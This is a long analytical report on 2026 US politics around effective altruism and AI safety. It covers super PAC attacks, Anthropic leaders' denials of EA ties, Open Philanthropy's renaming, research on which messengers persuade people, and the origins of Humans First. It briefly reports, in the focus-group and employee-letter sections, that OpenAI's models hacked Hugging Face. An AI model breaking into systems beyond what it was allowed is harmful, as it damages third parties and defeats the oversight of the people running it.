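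Democrats had a very good year, which explains many of these results better than anything about AI does. The big AI networks also left few general-election contests to learn from. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two largest spent $50.7 million on primaries and then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the fall.

### Frightening other politicians

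An attack on one candidate can work without moving any voters if it scares other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these super PACs are partly sending a signal that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry will become a target. A week before the vote, Bores claimed that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI.

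The prospect of $10 million in hostile advertising causes this kind of fear, whatever the ads are about. By the fall the fear seemed to be fading. Encode AI's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quotes Calvin's remark in Politico that Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" before the Bores race but not a particularly imposing one afterward. He has an interest in saying so, but some of the network's donors also pulled back. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, and in October Conway said he would not donate again.

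Election night gave politicians reason to worry about a different connection, to the AI industry. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign," according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Candidates who accept help from Anthropic's side will have to explain why Bores's warning doesn't apply to them.

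### How to measure the label's effect

Professional strategists with millions of dollars mostly left "effective altruism" out of the Bores race, which might suggest that the term doesn't move voters. Leading the Future's leaders had said they would run whatever campaign proved most effective. Bores's campaign claimed, in a sarcastic statement, that the group had paid to test obscure phrases from the AI debate on Upper East Side Democrats.

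The omission is some evidence of what the strategists believed. But they soon dropped AI regulation as well, so they may have been avoiding the whole subject rather than the movement in particular. Or they may have thought the label would work but attacks over Palantir would work better. They did use one form of the tie when they put Bankman-Fried's name on a mailer.

The label alone could have moved only a limited number of votes. About 2% of people nationally know what effective altruism is. If the same share of the district's voters knew, and all of them switched from Bores to Lasher because of it, the margin would change by four points, which is enough to matter in a close race. But that assumption is far too generous, since most people who know the movement like it. The share who know it is probably higher in a well-educated part of Manhattan, and an advertisement could explain the term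 to everyone else, so how voters react to an explanation matters more.

A randomized survey could test whether the attack works. Researchers would describe the same candidate to several groups of likely primary voters, changing one sentence. One group would read nothing about his donors. Another would read that some of them are effective altruists, and a third would also read a line on what the movement believes. Other groups would read about Bankman-Fried, Anthropic or Palantir. Researchers would assign the groups at random, so any clear difference in support would come from the sentence.

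The survey would need about 9,000 respondents. If 40% of voters support the candidate without any attack, researchers need about 1,500 people in each of the six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. That is far more people than a pollster could reach in one congressional primary, so the researchers would have to survey Democratic primary voters nationwide about an invented candidate. Respondents would also not hear the candidate reply, which would make the attack look more effective than it would be in a real campaign.

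A campaign could test the attack under more realistic conditions by sending an EA mailer to randomly chosen precincts and comparing their vote with that of other precincts. Leading the Future had enough money to do this in Manhattan. If it ran tests of either kind, it has not published the results.

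## How have organizations distanced themselves, and has it helped?

Since 2023, several organizations have played down their links to effective altruism. Anthropic's leaders say they don't belong to the movement, the movement's largest funder has changed its name, and some people who work on AI safety prefer to call their work something else. Reporters and officials still cite the ties, but it's unclear whether the distancing has helped, because nobody knows what the coverage would have been without it.

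### What Anthropic's leaders deny

OpenAI's misleading 2023 denial came from a spokesman and concerned the company's directors, while Anthropic's leaders have mostly spoken for themselves. Curi and Caputo reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had been working to distance itself from effective altruism, and quoted two statements from a 2025 Wired story. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization." Dario Amodei has also told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement.

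Daniela Amodei can decide what she calls herself, but the rest of her answer to Wired is harder to accept. She said that she was not "the expert on effective altruism" and that it seemed "a bit of an outdated term." She is married to Holden Karnofsky, and effective altruists soon pointed out that the couple's 2017 wedding website said they were both excited about effective altruism. The term was not going out of use, either. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted 2,943 people at its EA Global conferences in 2025, up 28% from 2,294 the year before.

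She gave a better answer in a later interview, comparing herself to someone who agrees with parts of a political ideology but has no political affiliation. She thereby acknowledged some shared beliefs and denied only the affiliation.

Dario Amodei's denial is difficult to test because effective altruism has no membership list. The nearest thing is Giving What We Can, which calls the people who sign its pledge members. Amodei was the 43rd to sign, making him one of the movement's earliest recruits. He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions while sharing a house with Karnofsky. These ties are old, and a person can change his mind in fifteen years, so the denial may well be true today, but it leaves out this history.

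His views on giving still resemble the movement's. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, he wrote in January 2026 that the rich are obliged to help with the inequality AI may cause, and that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He defended philanthropy by counting the lives saved by the Gates Foundation and by PEPFAR, the American program against HIV. Many billionaires with no link to effective altruism have made similar promises, so this is weak evidence of what he believes.

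Askell signed the same pledge and was once married to William MacAskill, but her statement was about the company, so the trust that helps oversee Anthropic is more relevant than her own past. In 2025 the trust's three members were a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of a charity that GiveWell has long supported, and Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote that the company is far more influenced by the movement than almost any other large company, but far less than the movement's own organizations. If that is right, "not a theme" understates the connection.

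The same employee fairly defended both women by noting that a reporter who searches years of public statements for the most damaging line can make almost anyone look evasive, and that a short quotation omits any concession the speaker made before it. Askell had also told Wired that she had met effective altruists at the company.

Anthropic has been quiet about some ties that it doesn't deny. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had hired Karnofsky that January to help with its safety strategy, without announcing it. The news came out after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Companies rarely announce a new member of the technical staff, but Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and had led the largest funder of AI safety. An announcement would have drawn some criticism, but without one, reporters could write that Anthropic had hired him "quietly."

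Dario Amodei gives a different reason for rejecting the suggestion that he is a pessimist. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that he and Anthropic had often explained AI's benefits better than people who call themselves optimists or accelerationists. His answer doesn't address how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, since a person can expect AI to cure diseases and still think it may well cause a catastrophe.

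### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by its communications director, gives three main reasons:

- It had worked almost entirely for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and now wanted to attract other donors who might assume it still did.
- People confused it with better-known organizations.
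- "Open" had referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency, including published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which it had given up as it grew.

Its leaders discussed changing its name in February 2025, hired a naming agency, and showed staff the new name that October. They liked the agency's suggestion, "Coefficient", because a coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with, and they hoped to do the same with donors' money.

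Funding figures support the first reason. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than the couple's foundation in 2024, before further growth in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that these outside donors had given mostly to global health. A donor who wants to reduce lead poisoning, for example, has an obvious reason to prefer a fund that doesn't look like someone else's private foundation.

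Neither of these announcements mentions effective altruism. The organization did discuss it in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a post for the movement's online forum. It answered "Nope" to the question of whether its relationship with the movement would change. It said it would keep funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and still saw the movement as a community that shared many of its goals.

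That answer counts against the theory that the organization changed its name to escape effective altruism, since an organization trying to break the link would hardly have published a promise to keep funding the movement. It also kept the movement's three tests for choosing causes and picked a name that several forum readers found nerdy. Still, it told the people who would welcome the link that nothing had changed, and didn't mention the subject in its announcements to everyone else. The timing doesn't settle the motive either, because work on the name began long before the Pentagon's campaign of September 2026 but well after FTX, the OpenAI board crisis and Politico's series on the fellows.

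According to the forum post, some journalists thought Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought it was part of the Open Society Foundations. The second confusion had a political side because George Soros, one of the American right's favorite targets, founded Open Society. A funder that hopes to work with Republicans benefits from ending that confusion, even if effective altruism played no part in the decision.

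### Words and grant lists

The funder also reorganized its programs into funds that outside donors can join. Two of them, the Effective Giving and Careers Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, pay for work to build the effective altruism community. Both names are accurate, but neither would give a congressional aide a reason to think of effective altruism.

In a change that drew less notice, Coefficient replaced its central grants database with a list of featured grants for each fund. A reader who wants to know whether a think tank took its money must now check several pages, and may not find grants that Coefficient left off the lists. Coefficient describes this as part of a redesign meant to make its work easier to understand, and that may be the only reason for it. But the change weakened the defense that the funder's grants are public.

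People who work on AI safety are also moving away from that phrase. Olvera writes that many of those she knows would rather not be called "AI safety." They study computer chips, cybersecurity, nuclear risk or the enforcement of export controls, and a narrower description is often more accurate. It also sounds better in Washington, where the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" when it renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute. An outsider can't tell whether a researcher who now says "cybersecurity" is trying to be precise or to avoid an argument.

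### Objections from inside the movement

Some of the angriest reactions to the Wired interview came from effective altruists. They objected that the answers suggested little connection to the movement, when anyone could establish otherwise in a few minutes. They didn't insist that the Amodeis call themselves members. One proposed that they could have said, briefly and truthfully, that many people at Anthropic are motivated by the movement's principles. Anthropic asks the public to believe its reports on how dangerous its models are, which outsiders can't easily check. If its leaders are evasive about something easy to check, readers have less reason to trust those reports.

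A second objection is that people who drop the effective altruist label avoid some trouble for themselves but leave the movement with fewer successful members to point to. If enough of them leave quietly, Sam Bankman-Fried remains the best-known effective altruist. The movement supplied Anthropic with early money, staff and ideas, and the movement's defenders think those who benefited should at least say so. Others replied that Anthropic has given plenty back through its safety research and its founders' pledges.

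This objection carries less weight against people who no longer believe in effective altruism, since they have no obligation to stay associated with it. It doesn't apply at all to the many people who came to AI safety by other routes, because they are being accurate when they reject the label. Former believers could be just as accurate if they also said when they left and what changed their minds.

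Some members also thought evasion was a bad tactic. They argued that hardly anyone outside the movement cares about it, so a nervous denial only convinces hostile reporters that they have found something. The claim that outsiders don't care is roughly true of the general public but less true of technology investors and Washington staff, who may know the movement mainly through FTX and Sam Altman's firing.

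Being open has drawbacks for individuals too. Someone who recruits leaders for the movement's organizations wrote that a fair number of candidates had turned down jobs because they didn't want strangers criticizing their personal lives. The argument over the wedding website was an example of what they feared, and several people in it thought quoting the site was unfair.

An organization can reject the effective altruist identity and still disclose its ties to the movement. The Horizon Institute claims no ideology but publishes its fellows' names, so it had an answer when accused of making "secret" placements.

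### The groups that kept the name

Organizations with "effective altruism" in their names can't easily disown it, and they didn't try to in the fall of 2026. Robinson told AFP he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now." He said the movement's ideas are strange enough that people misunderstand them in good faith, and that its members could explain them better.

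Students also kept advertising under the effective altruism name. In September, while the Pentagon was posting against the movement, *College EA Meetups Everywhere* listed 79 gatherings at universities in 15 countries and advised organizers to print a sign reading "EA MEETUP" in big letters. Effective Altruism Global listed nine conferences between September 19 and November 15, including ones in Wellington and Berlin.

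Olvera argues for openness because, she says, people are judging the movement by its loudest members while much of the rest stays silent. She cites what its donors have funded. They were the first large funders of the campaign to build more housing in American cities, and they supported the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine. They also backed efforts to restrict the pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to kill themselves. She writes that such bans cut suicides in Sri Lanka by about 70%. Few of the officials who attacked the movement in September would publicly object to any of this.

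In her essay, she also embraces effective altruism while distancing herself from the wing of AI safety that thinks extinction is more likely than not, which she blames instead. She suspects that many people in that wing privately think the chance is smaller and exaggerate it to get people to act, a serious accusation that she bases on conversations. A Republican aide who believed her might think better of malaria charities and trust AI safety groups less.

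Robinson made a similar distinction when he told AFP that it would be false to say effective altruism is AI safety, since global health has received much more money for many years. He is right about past funding, though the rapid growth in AI safety grants may soon change the balance.

The movement is also badly organized to answer attacks because it has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that this is a good thing even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told." When a reporter needs a comment within the hour, an AI company executive or an author predicting extinction is likely to answer, and neither will spend the interview on the movement's charity work, such as providing bed nets.

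Nolan and Forlini ask whether calling the movement an enemy of America will neutralize it or give it the biggest platform it has ever had. The surveys in which most people who knew the movement liked it can't settle that question, because many of those people probably found it through a friend, a book or a charity. Someone who first hears of it in a story about a "wacky cult" gets a different impression.

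Attendance figures don't yet show whether distancing has helped, either. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that the number of people engaging with its programs grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate decreases in 2023 and 2024, but that was before the September attacks. The only evidence since then is Robinson's claim of renewed growth, based on attendance at the New York conference of October 16–18, and AFP gives no number. The attacks had begun only about a month earlier, when many attendees had probably already made their plans. After FTX failed in November 2022, participation kept falling for two years, so any damage from 2026 might not show until 2027 or later. Conference attendance is also a poor measure of what Senate offices think of the movement.

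### Did distancing change the coverage?

Journalists and officials have continued to mention the ties. In February 2026, *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, a hostile opinion piece in the British online magazine spiked, called the Amodeis early advocates of effective altruism and identified Karnofsky's old organization as "Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)." InfluenceWatch also lists the former name, and it criticizes the announcement of the change for omitting Open Philanthropy Advisors, a separate nonprofit Tuna had formed. In September, the White House memo's author put Dario Amodei among the movement's builders, despite his years of denials.

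The denials became part of the coverage. The Standard opened an October article with "Dario Amodei says he is not part of it" and then turned to the friends, relatives and colleagues who are. A reporter who has a denial and a list of ties can present them as a contradiction, even when both are true. If Amodei had described the ties himself, reporters would have had less to expose, though opponents could have quoted him as admitting them.

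Still, published stories are a biased sample. They come from reporters who already knew about the ties or went looking for them, and distancing was never likely to work on those people. Suppose an aide receives a report on chip exports from a think tank funded by Coefficient Giving. The funder's old name might have reminded him of an article about billionaires and led him to put the report aside, but with the new name he reads it. Successes like this don't appear in news stories. They are also uncomfortable, since they depend on the aide not noticing something true about who paid for the report.

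It is hard to tell whether distancing has helped by comparing organizations. Anthropic denied being an effective altruist organization and drew more hostility from officials than any other AI company, but it had also fought the Pentagon over Claude and led the call to slow AI development, which may explain the hostility. Organizations that expect attacks have the most reason to distance themselves, so those that do so would probably get worse coverage than others even if the distancing helped.

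Some critics wouldn't accept any denial of membership. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a blogger who has had friends in this world for nearly twenty years, argues that disputes about who belongs are pointless. He cares about who has been formed by the movement's ideas and acts on them. He worries that such people are good at quantifying uncertainty within a model and bad at doubting the model itself. By that standard, Anthropic's first company value, which commits it to decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run," matters more than what its president calls herself. Someone in her position could satisfy Rao only by showing that she reasons differently.

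Less committed readers might be open to persuasion, and an experiment could show which answer works on them. Researchers would give congressional staff or ordinary voters an article about Anthropic's ties to effective altruism, identical except for its ending, in which the company denies the ties, frankly acknowledges them or declines to comment. They would then ask how much the readers trust Anthropic's warnings about AI.

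## Are messengers without EA ties more credible?

Many people who work on AI safety think conservatives would support regulation if the right person made the case. Research on persuasion gives this view some support, since people discount a speaker they believe is on the other side. But nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people the same warning about AI and changes only whether the speaker has ties to effective altruism. The group Humans First, the best-known attempt to find a new messenger for the right, was soon disputing claims that effective altruists had built it.

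### What research on persuasion predicts

Most people can't check a claim about advanced AI themselves, so they judge whether the speaker knows the subject and whether he has a reason to mislead them. Opponents of effective altruists accuse them of saying what their donors or ideology dictate, and rarely of knowing too little about AI. If that attack works, the same claim about AI should be more persuasive coming from someone who isn't open to that accusation.

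*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) measures how much such an attack can weaken a messenger's persuasiveness. In the experiment, a chatbot tried to correct the mistaken beliefs of 2,144 people. Warning people that the chatbot was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%, and they argued with it more. The researchers had told the chatbot to stay truthful, so they attribute the loss to what people thought of the source.

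*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) similarly found that credibility ratings from Ground News, a service that compares news coverage, made people much more likely to believe headlines that fit their politics. People discounted these ratings when the headlines did not fit.

A warning is also more credible if the speaker gives something up to make it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI researcher sincerely fears the technology. If 10% of sincere researchers would resign in protest, but only 1% of the others would, a resignation raises that chance to about 91%. If 60% of sincere researchers and 30% of the others would sign an open letter, a signature raises it only to 67%. An action is strong evidence of sincerity when insincere people are much less likely to take it. These percentages are invented, and sincere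 people can be wrong about AI.

### Experiments on who delivers the message

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) comes closest to a clean test of whether the messenger matters. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, that it harms the environment, or nothing. Each message came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a news outlet. The positive message raised them by about 20 points in both cases. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled refrigerator.

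This is a reason not to assume that messengers matter a great deal. But the study's subject was energy use, not human extinction, and nobody had told participants that the scientist or news outlet belonged to a suspect movement.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports another experiment, in which AI experts read either a passage about risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that didn't mention existential risk. Because the texts differed as well as the authors, a difference between the groups could come from the argument or from its author.

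Focus groups provide more direct but weaker evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about, and was much more persuasive.

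Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts, and other parts of the script changed too. Still, the July result is some evidence against the view that the EA label is the main obstacle, because conservatives didn't accept a warning that relied partly on Altman, who is not an effective altruist. They also supported specific safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so messengers may not need to convince people of the worst case to win support for some policies.

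Polls suggest that independent scientists might be more credible messengers on AI than company executives. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that 54% of Americans trusted independent scientists at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. Trust in scientists differs by party, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026), but the divide may be smaller for AI scientists. A 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center study found that the public views AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, but that these views divide less along party lines.

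Open advocates can persuade people too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard event with the author Nate Soares. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of power to AI rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. However, the attendees had chosen to come, and the study had no other speaker to compare with Soares. A student in the audience is also much easier to win over than a Republican aide who has read about the "Doomer Industrial Complex."

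### Who else is warning about AI

Populist conservatives made one of the most visible interventions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, the signatories objected to letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public. Critics of effective altruism make the same complaint about its donors, but the signatories meant the AI companies.

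Religious leaders took part in a declaration on AI that March. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) traces the declaration to a meeting of church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives in a New Orleans hotel. About 90 people came, and none knew who else would be there. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) lists faith groups, conservative media figures and labor unions among the declaration's backers. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site, names former national security adviser Susan Rice as a signatory. She served under President Obama, so her support probably helps more with Democrats.

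In September 2025 two parents, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, told a Senate subcommittee about the long exchanges their teenage sons had with chatbots before dying by suicide. What the parents spoke about may matter as much as who they are. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that harm to children and job losses had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A parent who warned about extinction instead might be much less effective.

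The best-known example among scientists is Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. That month he also signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Several of these people reached their views without help from effective altruists, but AI safety groups often gave them the platform. Opponents can therefore usually find a tie to the organizer even when they can't find one to the speaker. The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published the statement that Hinton signed. The Future of Life Institute convened the New Orleans meeting, and Humans First organized the letter to Trump.

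### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies know the technology and might lose money if development slows, so their warnings should be hard to dismiss. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace of that work.

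The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatures at launch, which had risen by the next day. The signers included Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the request came from company leaders as well as staff.

The signatures are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because many people risked little by signing. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes statements from OpenAI and Anthropic supporting the idea. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Meta declined to comment and Google had not responded when Gold's story ran, so employees there probably took a greater risk by signing.

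Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires the wording for another reason, which is that people with very different fears could sign it. The letter asks for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, and it never spells out the danger of extinction. That made it better for building a coalition, but a signature is weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is.

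Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September, which is harder to explain as public relations. Fortune (2026) reports that the political response was immediate and bipartisan, unlike the response to four earlier warnings, and that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." Three of Anthropic's safety researchers also publicly backed Coxon's account. His resignation doesn't fully explain the response, because the Hugging Face attack had already made such warnings more believable. Despite his resignation, right-wing accounts soon tied him to effective altruism.

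In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz argues that warnings about extinction aren't marketing or a plan for regulatory capture, because AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction. This is a reasonable point against the cruder versions of those charges, but a company that wanted to use fear in its marketing would still want to control who spoke and what they said.

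### How Humans First began

Humans First has a conservative leader with close ties to Trump's movement, but it began inside the Center for AI Safety, which effective altruists had funded. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account. Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Bannon's *War Room*, began discussing the project with the center's leaders in the summer of 2025. In January 2026, the center's managing director, Oliver Zhang, and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in California.

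Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer led its right. Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, helped organize the rally before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol but didn't take part in the attack. In April the group became openly conservative with Kremer as its chair, and its left wing began to form a separate organization. McCoy has since left, as has Allen, who wanted the group to stay nonpartisan.

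In March, Jordan Schachtel's publication The Dossier had run *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which called the group a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised to attract conservatives. David Sacks shared the charge on X in a post that drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models, called it "troubling."

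### Is it astroturf?

The Dossier is right about who founded Humans First, since Transformer names the same two people. It is also roughly right that the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Transformer counts more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer at Humans First, told NBC News that the center had incubated the group and given it a loan to be repaid from donations.

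Kremer's replies are less complete. She told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, that he hadn't donated to the center for several years, and that the two groups were already separate when she joined. There is no evidence that he gave to Humans First directly, but the center paid for its launch, and he had been one of the center's major funders. The conservative activist Brendan Steinhauser told Transformer that people from the center had asked him who could lead the conservative half, and that he recommended Kremer. His account makes it hard to treat her recruitment as separate from the center.

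As of the summer, Humans First hadn't repaid the loan. Kremer declined to say how large it was, and the group didn't answer Transformer's question about other funders. If the group uses the calendar year, its first annual federal tax return isn't due until May 2027, and the public version generally doesn't have to name donors.

The Dossier's claims about the group's purpose are much weaker. It says the group wants to control what AI systems may say, but it cites no proposal that would do so. The group's early campaign asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies. It also supported an AI "bill of rights" proposed by Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, according to Spitfire News. The Dossier acknowledges that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who signed the March declaration, may be sincere skeptics. Schachtel is himself a policy adviser to a group called Innovation Council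 Action, according to Transformer.

One reply came from Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who belongs to Humans First and calls himself both an effective altruist and a political conservative. He said Sacks had misrepresented the campaign, and urged effective altruists to fight back harder when senior officials smear them. Miller is a counterexample to the idea that any conservative in the group must be a dupe of the left, but he doesn't answer the questions about money, and conservatives are rare in the movement. The Center for AI Safety, the organization under attack, took almost the opposite line on X, saying that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, "the better," which makes it difficult for others to rally to the movement's defense.

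Humans First came close to being astroturf at its launch. It presented itself as a grassroots movement, but employees of an established nonprofit had set it up with borrowed money. However, Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people protesting against a data center in New Jersey, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke, at an event held with Humans First. They had their own reasons to be there, their politics varied widely, and most knew little about the group beyond its name.

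The move to the right didn't end the criticism. The Dossier called the move proof that the group had never been bipartisan or grassroots. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien then accused the group of using a left-wing network to organize its protests. Kremer gives a practical reason for the split, saying that activists on each side won't trust a group tied to the other.

### Independent, funded or open

The more independent messengers are, the less an AI safety group can expect them to say what it wants. Allen never accepted that AI would lead to collective ruin, and he left the group when he disliked its direction. Kremer has made data centers a central target. Stopping their construction might slow AI, but it wouldn't require anyone to test a model. Her past also limits her audience. She promoted false claims about the 2020 election and Obama's birthplace, and some progressives considering the New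 Jersey protest wrote to its organizer with concerns about the group's politics.

A funded messenger is easier to direct, but opponents can expose the funding. Suppose a speaker with no known ties would persuade 100 people in some audience. If the EA label reduced that number by 28%, as the charge of bias did for the chatbot, an open advocate would persuade 72. Suppose also that a group with hidden backers persuades 100 people while the secret lasts and 40 once it is out. Hiding the backers then persuades more people on average only if the chance of exposure is below 47%. The 40 is a guess, and the 28% comes from a different setting. But The Dossier published its charge in the same month that Humans First launched, and a group that attracts attention in Washington should expect someone to look up its incorporation papers. Exposure also hurts groups that hid nothing. The Dossier has used the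 story to cast child-safety campaigns as a front for the same network.

The Center for AI Safety doesn't seem to have changed its approach much. A hostile Protos article, *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, describes Irreplaceable, a campaign launched in August 2026 that was offering organizers $2,000 a week to arrange student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Ornstein works for the center and is also a strategist for Irreplaceable. The campaign's public pages list no donors.

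Groups like these could protect themselves by publishing a few facts on the day they launch:

- who incorporated the group and where those people work
- every large gift or loan, with the amount, the terms and the lender's own main funders
- which employees also work for a funder
- who can change the group's positions or replace its leader
- for an open letter, who drafted it and which companies commented on the text

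Humans First could have disclosed most of this in a paragraph. Kremer would still have had to defend the loan, but she could have pointed to its terms. Some donors would refuse to be named, and a skeptical conservative might stop reading after seeing Moskovitz's name.

Disclosing a funder takes little space. Transformer's article does it in the passage about the Center for AI Safety's money, where it notes that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder. The Dossier dismissed NBC's more sympathetic report partly because, it said, the Tarbell Center pays the reporter's salary. The Dossier would have had more trouble presenting Transformer's funding as a discovery, because the article had already disclosed it.

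## Have AI safety advocates lost access to officials?

Some people have lost meetings or jobs, but the clearest cases involved ties to Anthropic, a company in open conflict with the Trump administration, rather than to effective altruism. White House officials advised against a meeting between President Trump and Dario Amodei, and a former Anthropic researcher lost the top job at a federal AI testing center almost immediately after getting it. Yet a small lobbying group led by a self-described effective altruist held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years.

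### What counts as access

An outsider can check whether officials meet a group, whether committees invite it to testify, whether people with ties to it get government posts, and whether offices ask for its help with legislation. A meeting takes only half an hour of an aide's time, but a senator who puts a group's wording into his bill risks some of his reputation, so adopting the wording is a much better sign of trust.

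The accounts vary in quality too, and deserve weight in roughly this order:

1. A named person describes a particular event, such as an office accepting an edit to its bill.
2. A named person gives a general impression, for example that Congress takes the subject seriously.
3. An unnamed person describes an event or gives a reason for it.
4. Someone repeats what another person or publication reported.

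Most of the evidence that advocates still have access comes from named advocates, while the evidence that they have lost it comes mainly from unnamed officials and second-hand reports. This difference doesn't by itself make the losses doubtful, because advocates want to publicize their successes and officials have little reason to say on the record that they snubbed someone.

### "A little too weird"

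The most explicit refusal appears in the September 2026 story about the White House memo on effective altruism. Months earlier, some Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. A senior official told Axios that White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The official was senior enough to know about the decision but was unnamed, and the story gives no exact date for the request.

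Taken literally, the remark means the official thought the two men wouldn't get along personally. Politics probably mattered too, since many in the White House disliked Anthropic's Democratic staff and, according to the same story, its "strange Californians." The evidence that effective altruism was the reason comes from a different person, a source close to the administration who called Amodei "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach to innovation." But that source was explaining why Trump's allies dislike Amodei, not why he didn't get the meeting.

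The timing also counts against effective altruism as the main reason. The memo can't have caused the refusal, because it began circulating months later. By September the movement's name was a popular insult in the administration, yet the official used the word "weird" instead. "Weird" may also have referred to Amodei's beliefs, but nobody has said so.

### The meeting Amodei did get

On April 17, 2026, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting the decision in court. According to Axios, both sides wanted to keep that dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. A Trump adviser said the matter had reached Wiles because "everyone's complaining," and that she would listen to Amodei and decide what to believe.

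The meeting was about Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected organizations because of its strong hacking abilities. Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported beforehand, in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, that Wiles planned to ask Amodei about it. Treasury wanted access, partly because criminals might use a similar tool to break into banks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) quotes the White House calling the conversation "productive and constructive." When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said, "I have no idea."

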